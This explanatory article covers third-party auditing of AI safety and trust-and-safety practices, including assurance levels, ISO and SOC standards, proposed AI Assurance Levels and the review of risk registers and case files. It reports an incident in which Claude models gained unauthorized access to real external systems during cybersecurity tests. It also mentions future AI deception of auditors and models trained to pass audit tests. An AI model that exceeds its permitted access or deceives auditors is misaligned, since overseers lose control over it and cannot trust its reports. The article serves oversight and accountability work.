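# Third-Party Auditing of AI Safety and Trust-and-Safety Practices

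## What a third-party audit is

A third-party audit is a systematic examination in which an independent body measures a company's systems or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. In artificial intelligence (AI) and online services, these are mostly practices for preventing harm, such as how the developer of a large AI model stops it from helping with a cyberattack, or what a chat app does when a child writes about suicide. Online services call this work trust and safety. Outside examiners have long been routine in accounting, aviation and consumer goods, but they are newer to AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. They say this gap matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose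 models.

### The parties and the parts

The basic structure of an audit comes from accountancy. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), distinguishes three parties. The auditee is responsible for the subject of the audit, the auditor examines it, and the intended users rely on the report. For a chatbot, the users could be a regulator, an insurer, a school or a parent. ICAEW requires at least one user other than the people responsible for the subject, but that user can be inside the same company, so an audit can be sound without informing the public. For example, a board may commission an audit of its own managers.

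An audit also has five parts: a subject, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a report. (ICAEW's list counts the three-party relationship as an element and includes the conclusion in the written report.) Competent people must be able to identify and measure the subject consistently. "The safety of our chatbot" is too vague to meet this requirement, but "how the chatbot and its staff handled conversations between January and June in which users under 18 mentioned self-harm" is specific enough.

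Criteria are the rules, standards or promises that the auditor measures the subject against, and the auditor needs them before the work starts. ICAEW says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Completeness is easy to miss. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the example of a coffee pot. A standard for the electrical safety of the cord doesn't cover the heating element, so it is no use to a buyer worried about the whole pot. A chatbot audit that covers typed messages but not voice calls is incomplete in the same way. Criteria can also be too lenient. A company may choose its own policies as the criteria, and it will pass easily if it has promised little.

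Evidence means documents, case files, figures, interviews and tests. The auditor uses it to reach a conclusion, which need not be a plain pass or fail; the International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) defines an audit as a process for finding the extent to which the auditee meets the criteria. The conclusion carries a degree of confidence, or assurance, that depends on how much work the auditor did. Readers tend to assume more assurance than the audit provides. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public takes a clean audit as proof that there is no fraud, while auditors see their task as much more modest.

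### First, second and third parties

A company carries out a first-party audit on itself. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, also classifies an internal audit by a hired consultant as first-party if the consultant acts for the company and under its control. A second-party auditor has a user's interest in the result, and is typically a customer checking a supplier. A third-party auditor is independent of the company being audited and has no such interest.

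Independence here means freedom from another organization's control or authority. This is a stricter requirement than the one for internal auditors. Under the definition reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*, internal auditors can show independence simply by having no responsibility for the activity being audited. ISO/IEC also warns against confusing the first-, second- and third-party labels with the parties to a contract, so an auditor paid by the auditee can still count as a third party. Whether a paying client gains control in practice is a separate and difficult question.

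ISO's guidelines list government agencies among third-party auditors, but the ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent users. For AI, it is more useful to treat government inspection as separate from both, because inspectors act under legal powers and can trigger penalties, while private auditors usually have only the access that a contract or statute provides and can do little more than report their findings.

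### What an audit is not

Much of the confusion in this field comes from calling every external review of an AI product an audit. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization running it. They define verification as checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit normally includes both, but neither is an audit on its own.

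The ISO/IEC vocabulary limits verification to claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained. For claims about future use, an examiner can offer at most validation, which confirms that the claim is plausible. An examiner could therefore verify a company's claim that its chatbot showed a crisis line in 97 percent of flagged conversations last quarter, but not its claim that its next model will be safe for teenagers.

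Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, runs outside evaluations of AI products that children use. Its *AI products need a key benchmark* compares this approach to independent crash-test ratings for cars. Academic researchers often call similar work an audit. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports an "audit" of how popular chatbots handle a user's age. The researchers wrote a library of prompts, asked the chatbots to estimate the user's age, and had another AI model label the answers, which it did with 94 percent accuracy. Third-party evaluation of this kind can catch a failure that the company has never admitted, but prompts alone cannot show whether the company knew about the failure or had a procedure for it.

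Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) counts it as part of auditing, and Brundage and colleagues want adversarial testing to be a core component of audits of misuse and security. Both positions are reasonable as long as red-teaming is only one component of the audit. A red team reports the weaknesses it found, which doesn't by itself establish whether the company meets a given requirement. If the team finds none, it may only have run out of time or skill.

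Certification is third-party attestation, meaning a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process, system or person meets specified requirements. Carnahan and Phelps stress that tests and inspections only produce information, on which somebody may later base an attestation. An audit can support a certificate, but it can also end in a list of failings and no certificate. A company's attestation about itself is called a supplier's declaration, which Carnahan and Phelps consider suitable where failure would do little damage, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. In accreditation, a recognized body vouches for the competence of the certifiers and testers.

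A transparency report is the company's own account of its conduct. AI developers publish similar documents, called model cards and system cards, that describe a model's behavior and risks. Brundage and colleagues think publication alone cannot settle whether to trust a developer. Many relevant details are confidential for good reason, others take an expert to interpret, and outside readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

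### Four things an audit of AI harms needs

An auditor looking into harm from an AI product needs a documented risk assessment, a structured response protocol, measurable performance metrics and external verification. Pellow, an invented company, illustrates how these depend on one another. It runs a companion chatbot, which people talk to as they would to a friend, and many of its users are teenagers.

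Pellow's risk assessment is a written account of what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each harm is, and what the company does about it. If it only ranked self-harm among minors as the most serious risk, it would not commit anyone to act when a case came up overnight.

Pellow writes a response protocol. When a software filter detects talk of self-harm, the chatbot must drop any role-play and display a crisis line, and a trained employee must read the conversation within 15 minutes. The written protocol is good, but nobody tests it, so nobody notices that the filter misses the slang teenagers use or that the night shift has no trained reader. Without the risk assessment, Pellow also wouldn't know whether it should have written a protocol for eating disorders or sexual approaches by adults instead.

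An audit can also check a company's metrics. Pellow announces that its self-harm filter is "98 percent accurate." Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a sample involved self-harm, and the filter flagged 400 conversations, 392 of them correctly. Then 98 percent of the flags were correct (392 out of 400), but the filter caught only 39 percent of the real cases (392 out of 1,000), which is the figure a parent would want. Nobody outside Pellow can find this out without the sample and the definition of "accurate."

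External verification uncovers the night shift and the 39 percent, but it depends just as heavily on the other three. If a company has no risk assessment, protocol or figures, an outsider can only test the chatbot and report what happened. That is an evaluation rather than an audit, and the company can reply that it never promised anything different.

### Exists, followed, works

An auditor of Pellow's protocol could be answering any of three questions, and a report that does not make clear which one invites misreading.

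| Question | What the auditor does | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the procedure exist? | Reads the protocol, checks its date and who approved it, asks the night shift to produce a copy | Staff may ignore it |
| Do people and software follow it? | Draws a random sample of flagged conversations and times each human response | The response may do no good, and the sample leaves out every case the filter missed |
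| Does it reduce harm? | Compares what happens to users with and without the protocol, for example while Pellow introduces it region by region | The effect may fade when the model or its users change |

The work gets harder with each row of the table. An auditor can confirm that a procedure exists by spending an afternoon with the company's files. To check that staff follow it, the auditor needs logs and some confidence that they are complete. Finding out whether it reduces harm requires a comparison, which is difficult because the worst harms are rare and happen offline. A company can follow its procedure exactly and still have no effect, for example if it shows the crisis line every time but teenagers close it and carry on.

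What an audit can establish depends largely on how its criteria are written. Carnahan and Phelps contrast a design standard for a water pipe, which requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, with a performance standard, which requires a pipe that withstands a given pressure and a test to prove it. Most rules about online harm so far are closer to design standards. California's SB 1119, a 2026 law on companion chatbots whose main duties begin in July 2027, requires a documented risk assessment and independent child safety audits. According to the official digest published by CalMatters (2026), the auditor must report whether the operator has "established and adhered to" policies and practices to comply. That wording covers whether the policies exist and whether the operator follows them. Evidence about harm itself comes mainly from the company's own risk assessment, which must summarize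 its evaluations of each harm the law covers. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of such harm to minors, but the digest of the law as passed does not include that duty.

### How the practice reached AI

Third-party audits follow the model of financial auditing, in which a private examiner reads confidential records and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can use. Product testing added the use of laboratories. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organization, to show that companies will pay for certification voluntarily if buyers avoid goods without it. Governments have tended to make such checks mandatory after disasters. The United States, for example, began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a 1937 drug, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people.

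Computer systems had auditors well before modern AI. Manheim and colleagues date standards such as COBIT, a framework for controlling corporate information technology, to at least the 1990s. Audits of algorithms for bias and other ethical failings came later, followed by safety work such as the red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4. Manheim and colleagues object that most of this effort goes into examining the finished model. They point out that tampering with training data can leave no visible trace in the resulting model, so an auditor has to look into how the company built it. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to assess the whole organization, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

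When audits look at the company more widely, AI developers resemble online platforms. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover harms including the generation of child sexual abuse material, emotional dependence and the encouragement of self-harm, and trust-and-safety teams at social networks already deal with similar harms. Illinois has an audit law for frontier developers, and the European Union has extended its audit duties for platforms to a chatbot. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that all three services now fell under the strictest tier of its law on online services. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the list. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November as the deadline for compliance.

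ChatGPT was designated under the Digital Services Act as a search engine, which the Act defines as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued for this reading since 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). The new duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users. OpenAI must assess and reduce that function's risks, undergo independent audits, provide access to data and publish transparency reports. Reddit has similar duties for its forums, and Roblox for its games.

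## Audit standards and levels of assurance

A law that requires an audit leaves open which criteria the auditor should use and how certain the auditor must be. Professional standards address these questions separately. Assurance standards cover how to gather evidence and word a conclusion on almost any subject. Other standards describe how a company should run its AI or trust-and-safety work, and auditors can use them as criteria. The assurance standards are mature, but the criteria for AI are much newer, and most of them concern how a company organizes its work rather than how safe its products are.

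### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants often examine things other than financial statements, such as greenhouse gas emissions or compliance with a law. The general standard for this work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). An auditor may approve information that contains a material error, meaning one serious enough to change a reader's decision. The standard offers two levels of assurance, which differ in how much of this risk the auditor accepts. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The standard sets no percentage for either level of risk. Limited assurance can fall anywhere from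 just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports can rest on very different amounts of work.

Readers can recognize the level of assurance from the report's wording. A reasonable assurance report gives a positive opinion, for example that "the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". A limited assurance report uses a double negative, such as that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has not complied. If an auditor checked Pellow's rule that staff must read flagged conversations within 15 minutes, a reasonable assurance opinion would be that they do, while a limited assurance conclusion would be only that a smaller amount of checking turned up no sign of serious lateness. The EU's rules for platform audits require reasonable assurance.

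The two levels also differ in how the auditor treats internal controls, the procedures meant to keep a company's records and conduct correct. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm, by more than asking the staff responsible, that the company has put them in place. An auditor who plans to rely on a control, or who has no other way to get adequate evidence, must also test whether it works. For limited assurance, the auditor considers how the company produced its information, identifies where errors are likely and checks those areas. An auditor who finds signs of a material error must investigate until it is clear whether the error is real. The IAASB does not allow an auditor to switch from reasonable to limited assurance because there is too little evidence for reasonable assurance.

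Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because audit evidence is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive". An auditor can reach a less favorable conclusion at either level. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor approves the subject except for a stated problem. An adverse conclusion means the errors are material and widespread. If missing records or a company's restrictions leave the auditor without enough evidence for any conclusion, the auditor issues a disclaimer.

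### Design and operation in SOC 2

Technology companies often give their business customers a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations governed by the AICPA, the American accountants' body. AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* explains that a type 1 report covers whether the company has designed its controls suitably, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Pellow's 15-minute rule is a sensible control on paper and might pass a type 1 examination. A type 2 examination covering January to June should uncover the night shift without a trained reader, because the auditor would test responses from the whole period.

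However, SOC 2 examinations don't typically cover rules like Pellow's. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor uses them to judge whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements. A chatbot company's SOC 2 report may therefore be good evidence of how well it protects stored conversations, but it would not normally cover what the chatbot says to a suicidal teenager. Parents would also be unlikely to see the report, since SOC 2 reports are only for readers who know the system well enough to interpret them, such as business customers and some regulators.

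The SOC 2 label also doesn't show how carefully the auditor worked. The AICPA says on its web page *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor, though the allegations may be wrong. It promises to act against members if the auditors involved broke professional standards, were unlicensed or had not enrolled in peer review.

### Standards for managing AI

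ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to control its AI work. An auditor can conclude that a company has a system that meets the standard for assessing AI risks, deciding what to do about them, checking its own performance and correcting failures. The conclusion applies only to the part of the company that the certificate covers.

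In July 2025, ISO published a separate standard for certifiers, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006). It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI, the British standards body, argues that certifiers' staff need special competence criteria because the market is new. Quinn reports that BSI wanted to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide whether a certifier is competent and consistent. They do not examine the AI products of the certifier's clients.

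A company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell an unsafe product, because the certifier examines how the company manages its risks and doesn't set a maximum level of risk. Suppose Pellow discovers that its filter catches only 39 percent of conversations about self-harm. It records the problem, assigns an engineer to it and schedules a review in six months. A certifier might find nothing wrong with this, even though the filter would meanwhile keep missing most of these conversations. The certificate is still useful because a company with a working management system is more likely to discover such a problem.

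Certifying a product is a different activity with its own general standard, ISO/IEC 17065. ISO says that ISO/IEC 42006 can be built into wider schemes for AI products, but someone would still have to write the product requirements, such as the minimum share of self-harm conversations a filter must catch.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives auditors even less to check a company against. NIST published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (work out where a system will be used and whom it could harm), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them). Each organization decides how much risk to tolerate, and NIST does not certify anyone against the framework. An auditor can report which of the framework's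 outcomes a company has achieved, but a claim to "follow the NIST framework" is hard to audit unless the company specifies which outcomes it means and what would count as achieving them.

### A standard for trust and safety

*Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* (Tews, 2026) describes a similar problem in trust and safety, where organizations adopted their own, often conflicting, standards. In response, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a group of technology companies, wrote the Safe Framework. ISO and IEC adopted the partnership's text through a procedure for specifications written outside their own committees, and published it as the international standard ISO/IEC 25389 on June 25, 2025. Technology companies therefore largely wrote the criteria for judging their own industry.

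ISO/IEC's *The safe framework* (2025) is organized around five commitments, which cover product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. Companies can meet them through the practices it lists or through alternatives. The framework allows this flexibility because services face different risks, and highly prescriptive rules would be too broad for some and too narrow for others. An assessor first chooses one of three levels of assessment, L1 to L3, based on the company's size and the product's impact. The assessment then has five stages: discover, identify, assess, test and report.

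The result is a judgment of how mature a company's practices are. This judgment is hard to turn into a public pass-or-fail verdict because ISO describes the document as a framework of recommendations. The document is also meant for the company's internal use and does not cover public reporting. A third-party auditor could still use the commitments as criteria, but the auditor and the company would have to agree on what evidence satisfies each one and whether to publish the result.

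Some newer standards are narrower. Robinson's *ISO adopts international standard to protect children online* describes ISO/IEC 27566-1, a framework for systems that check a user's age while protecting privacy and security. An auditor could use it for one part of a child-safety audit, but it would not help them judge how a chatbot responds to a user identified as 13.

### Eight principles for auditing frontier developers

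The most detailed proposal for audits of frontier developers comes from Brundage and colleagues, who set out eight principles in January 2026. Several of them work for organizations that test, certify or insure AI systems, including METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. These organizations would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal. Brundage and colleagues are nevertheless frank about what auditors cannot yet do.

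The first principle is to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The authors tested this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every case that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. The authors deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. They also compared the list with existing rules and found that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, did not include emergent social phenomena. An auditor who used only those laws as criteria would miss the harms that most concern parents.

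The second principle is to examine the whole company. An audit can be right about the system it tested and still mislead readers about the developer, which the authors call an abstraction error. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the flagship product, while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the test, so the result no longer applies.
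- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software has it carry out a long chain of actions.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not. A thief could copy the model and run it without any of the company's safeguards.

To avoid such errors, the lead auditor should look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance, including who decides on a release and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

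Two more principles are that every audit should state its level of assurance, and that the auditor's access should match that level and the risks involved. For example, auditors may need versions of a model without its safeguards to find out what would happen if the safeguards failed. Companies worry about leaks, so the paper suggests methods already used in mergers, such as isolated digital environments for sensitive files. The auditor's tests should be protected too, because a company that can watch them could train its next model to pass them.

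The fifth principle, continuous monitoring, responds to how quickly AI products change. An auditor might review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor the live product all the time. The audit's conclusion would lapse if the facts it depended on changed. Deciding which changes matter is difficult, and according to the paper, nobody has agreed on how large a change in a model should trigger a new review.

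The last three principles concern the auditor's conduct. Auditors should be independent experts, and lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they examine. In other industries, a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to independence, but the paper suggests this limit may be too strict for AI because there are so few frontier developers. It also calls for research into alternatives to payment by the auditee. To be rigorous, auditors should choose their own tests, decide in advance what would count as success, and record enough for another auditor to repeat the work. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but the record should show what it objected to. Finally, the results should be clear. The board would receive the full report, and the public would get at least a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions.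 If the company writes its own summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair.

### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures in the table are their estimates, which they describe as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Scope | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One AI system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states |
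| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; about $1 million or more | One or more systems, and wider company practices | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | In principle, everything the company does | Full access to all models; detailed records of computing use; all relevant staff and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
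| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including possible tampering with chips | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This resembles the double negative of a limited assurance report and has the same weakness, since a more skilled or patient tester might have found something. The authors concede that some other fields would not count such work as an audit. They consider METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the first examples.

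The main change at AAL-2 is that the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence rather than the company's statements. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that the examined model is the one customers are using, and compares written policy with what staff say happens in practice. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but they are unlikely to expose determined fraud or a secret training run.

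An audit at AAL-3 should uncover most concealment, but the authors say a very skeptical party would still not rely on the result when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for such cases. It draws on the verification of arms control treaties, and the authors suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

AALs do not correspond neatly to the accountants' two levels. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can give reasonable assurance on a very narrow subject, such as Pellow's response times in March, and the work might take only a couple of weeks. The AAL scale combines confidence with breadth because it is meant to show how well an audit supports conclusions about a whole company, so a precise and reliable finding about a single system would rank low. Reports on frontier developers would therefore be clearer if they stated both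 the AAL and the level of assurance for each conclusion.

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could be defined as companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

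### Why the two highest levels are not yet feasible

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 very difficult, at the least, and AAL-4 infeasible with the technology of early 2026. They give three reasons.

One difficulty at these levels is completeness. The auditor must be confident that the company has left out nothing important, and even a small act can matter a great deal, such as an employee switching off a safety feature or carrying a model out of a data center on a USB stick. One remedy is to account for all of a company's computing power, so that it has little left for a secret training run. Researchers are working on "proof-of-training" methods that would confirm how a company produced a given model, but these are not ready for use on the largest systems. A simpler method is to pay rewards to employees who report hidden computers or models. The paper adds that auditors will eventually have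 to consider deception by the AI systems themselves, which it estimated was at least a few months away at the time of writing.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a skeptic is often what a company most needs to protect from thieves and rivals. Cryptography may help. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about its private data without revealing anything else about the data, but such proofs still take too much computing power to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a different system, in which the auditor can test the model without seeing it and the company cannot see the tests. They have tried it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

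The third difficulty is keeping the conclusion up to date, since a company can change a safeguard almost instantly. Auditors could work inside the company with the same access as its staff, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They could also use existing devices that send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data center and let nothing back in. Such a device might let an auditor confirm that the machines are running an approved model and not training a new one.

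The paper estimated that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Both dates are guesses that depend on engineering nobody had yet done at full scale.

### Auditing without a settled standard

A common objection to AI safety audits is that there is no settled standard to audit against, and Brundage and colleagues largely accept this premise. They write that no criteria for frontier AI are both universally accepted and detailed enough, and that laws mostly require companies just to have some kind of safety policy. A company audited against its own policies benefits from promising little, but if auditors supply the criteria, companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. Two honest auditors could also examine the same model and disagree, and a reader would have no way to tell which was right.

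One argument for starting audits before standards are complete is that standards grow out of practice. Traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months, so waiting for a complete standard could mean auditing against an outdated one. Early audits show which kinds of access and evidence are useful, and regulators can later make the best practices compulsory. One proposal is therefore to keep general goals stable, change methods as the technology changes, and have an oversight body inspect the auditors. Manheim and colleagues likewise favor a standing board that would keep revising audit standards. There is already some evidence that standards can develop through practice. The AI Evaluator Forum has issued AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts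 of interest, bars payment that depends on the result, and protects their freedom to choose methods. These rules cover how to conduct an evaluation but don't establish how much risk is acceptable.

Accountants' rules also weaken the objection. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognized expert body with a transparent process, but it also lets auditors use criteria written for a single engagement. Those criteria must be available to readers and must not produce a misleading report. Vague expectations do not qualify as criteria. If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the auditor can examine that part and make clear that the report does not cover the rest.

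On these terms, an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it described, followed its own release procedure or answered warnings within 15 minutes. These are matters of fact, and the company's own claim can serve as the criterion. The objection is much stronger when the conclusion is that a model is "safe enough", because that depends on how much risk the public should bear, which more auditing experience will not settle. Some researchers propose that governments set the maximum risk in certain areas and leave private bodies to work out how to stay below it. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest testing the existing criteria by giving different auditors the same evidence and measuring how often they reach the same conclusion.

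## Evidence from documents and case files: risk assessments and response protocols

An audit usually starts with documents that show what the company has committed to do. For harm from AI products, the two main documents are the risk assessment and the response protocol. Reading both may take only a few days, but most of the work is comparing them with records not written for an audit, such as launch logs, engineers' messages, user complaints and individual case files.

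### Examining a risk assessment

The auditor first looks for harms that the company left out. People who start from the company's list tend to accept how it frames the risks, so it helps to draw up a separate list before reading it. Sources for this list include the relevant law, the complaints inbox, incidents at similar companies and a feature-by-feature review of the product. If Pellow, the invented chatbot company, added voice calls in March and its risk assessment mentions only typed messages, the assessment has a serious gap, even if the rest is careful. If the company considered a harm and dismissed it, the auditor should find a record of who did so and why.

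The auditor next checks the risk scores, which companies commonly calculate by rating likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Each number should have a definition, such as "more than once a month" for a likelihood of 4. The auditor may also ask two people who haven't seen the company's scores to rate the same evidence. If they disagree widely, the scores mean little. Multiplication also hides the difference between a trivial annoyance that happens daily (5 × 1) and a very rare death (1 × 5), so the auditor should read the two numbers separately. Earlier drafts are also worth requesting, since a likelihood that fell from 4 to 2 in the week before launch needs an explanation.

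Each score should rest on something the auditor can look up, such as test results, case counts or published research. For a new product, the only basis may be someone's judgment, which is acceptable if the assessment identifies it as judgment and names the person. The evidence also has to fit the risk. For example, tests on messages written by adults in English reveal little about how a filter handles messages written by teenagers in Spanish.

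Every serious risk then needs a specific measure and a named person responsible for it. The auditor checks that the measure exists in the live system, because a documented safeguard may be missing in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real external systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An auditor who read only the test plan would have seen a safe design and missed the mistake in the network settings.

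The auditor compares dates to find out whether the company finished its assessment before launch. Anyone can change the date on a document, so its version history, the email that circulated it and the minutes of the meeting where it was discussed are better evidence. The auditor compares these with the log showing when engineers first switched the feature on for real users, which may be well before the public announcement. Suppose Pellow gave voice calls to 5 percent of its users on March 3, finished the risk assessment on March 10 and announced the feature on March 12. The assessment was a week late, even though it was finished before the announcement.

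A risk assessment may be completed on time and still have no influence on the launch. The auditor therefore asks who could have stopped the launch, and whether that person has ever stopped or changed one. If Pellow has launched 30 features and no risk assessment has altered any of them, it is more likely that staff fill in the form after making the decision than that every feature was safe. It is also a warning sign if the person who approves the risk has a bonus that depends on the launch.

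### One line of a risk register

A risk register is the table in which a company lists its risks, usually one to a line. Pellow's entry for self-harm might contain the following:

| Field | Pellow's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A user talks about self-harm and no trained person responds in time |
| Risk before any measures | Likelihood 4, severity 5, total 20 |
| Measures | A filter detects the conversation, the chatbot shows a crisis line, and a trained employee reads the conversation within 15 minutes |
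| Owner | Head of trust and safety |
| Remaining risk | Likelihood 1, severity 5, total 5 |
| Accepted by | Chief product officer, February 20 |

The description of the harm is specific enough to check, but it covers only the danger of a missing response. The chatbot might also encourage the user, which is a separate harm with different causes and needs its own line. The starting likelihood is easy to support if Pellow counted such conversations over the past year.

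According to this entry, the measures cut the likelihood from 4 to 1. In Pellow's sample of 1,000 conversations about self-harm, the filter caught 392. If a trained employee read 294 of those within 15 minutes, and the other 98 arrived at night and waited until morning, then the measures worked as designed in 294 conversations, and 706 users got no timely response from a person. A remaining likelihood of 1 is impossible to defend on these figures, even assuming that a prompt response helps.

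The auditor would then interview the risk owner. If the head of trust and safety has no say over the budget for night staff, somebody else controls the risk. The chief product officer's approval is also in doubt, because it was for a total of 5 and the true figure may be close to 20. The auditor can report that Pellow accepted the risk on the basis of a wrong number, but can rule that 20 is too high only if the audit criteria set a limit.

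### Examining a response protocol

A response protocol has to work for a tired employee at three in the morning, so the auditor reads it with specific cases in mind. California's chatbot law requires a crisis protocol, but companies also need protocols for harms that no law mentions.

The protocol begins with detection. Warnings can reach a company through its software, a parent's email, a police officer's call or a journalist's question, and the auditor checks that they all go to the same team. That team then triages the cases, sorting them by severity. The protocol should define each severity level with examples and include instructions for when staff are unsure, because a case first assigned to the wrong level will usually get the wrong deadline and the wrong people.

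The main question about a time limit is when it starts. "Within 15 minutes" could run from the user's message, from the filter's alert or from the moment an employee opens the case. If it runs from the moment the case is opened, a company can meet its target however long the case sat unread. The auditor also checks that the limit applies on nights and weekends.

Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority. The protocol should name the role that handles escalated cases, a deputy, and a way to reach both. The person in that role needs the power to act, for example by switching off a feature. The protocol should also specify when the company tells victims, parents, emergency services or regulators, and who decides. External rules, such as Illinois's on incident reporting by frontier developers, set some of the deadlines for these notifications.

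Good records have automatic timestamps, preserve the original conversation and show any later edits. Because they contain some of users' most sensitive writing, they create a privacy risk, and the protocol should limit who can open them and how long the company keeps them. After a serious case, staff should review the case to find the cause and agree on changes. The auditor can use last year's reviews to check whether the company made those changes.

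### Tracing cases from first signal to closure

The auditor follows individual cases from the first signal to closure through the filter log, case-management system, staff rota and telephone bill. A company that knows an audit is coming can rewrite its policies in a week, but inventing six months of consistent records across all four sources is much harder.

The auditor chooses cases at random from the raw log of alerts, because a folder of completed cases prepared by the company will leave out those that staff lost or never opened. Random selection also lets the auditor draw conclusions about cases outside the sample. If a sample of 60 cases contains no missed deadlines, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the company misses fewer than 5 percent of its deadlines. That could still mean dozens of missed deadlines a year at a large service, and a small sample may include hardly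 any cases from the night shift. The auditor would therefore draw extra cases from nights and weekends, and read every case at the highest severity level if there are few enough.

Suppose that at 2:10 on a Sunday morning, a Pellow user wrote about wanting to die. The filter log shows an alert within seconds, and the chat log shows that the crisis line appeared. The case system assigned medium priority, although the protocol requires top priority for any mention of suicide. An employee opened the case at 8:40 and closed it three minutes later with the note "no action needed". Pellow's monthly report still counts the case as on time because its clock started at 8:40. The file shows a triage error, a night shift without cover and a misleading statistic, none of which is visible in the protocol.

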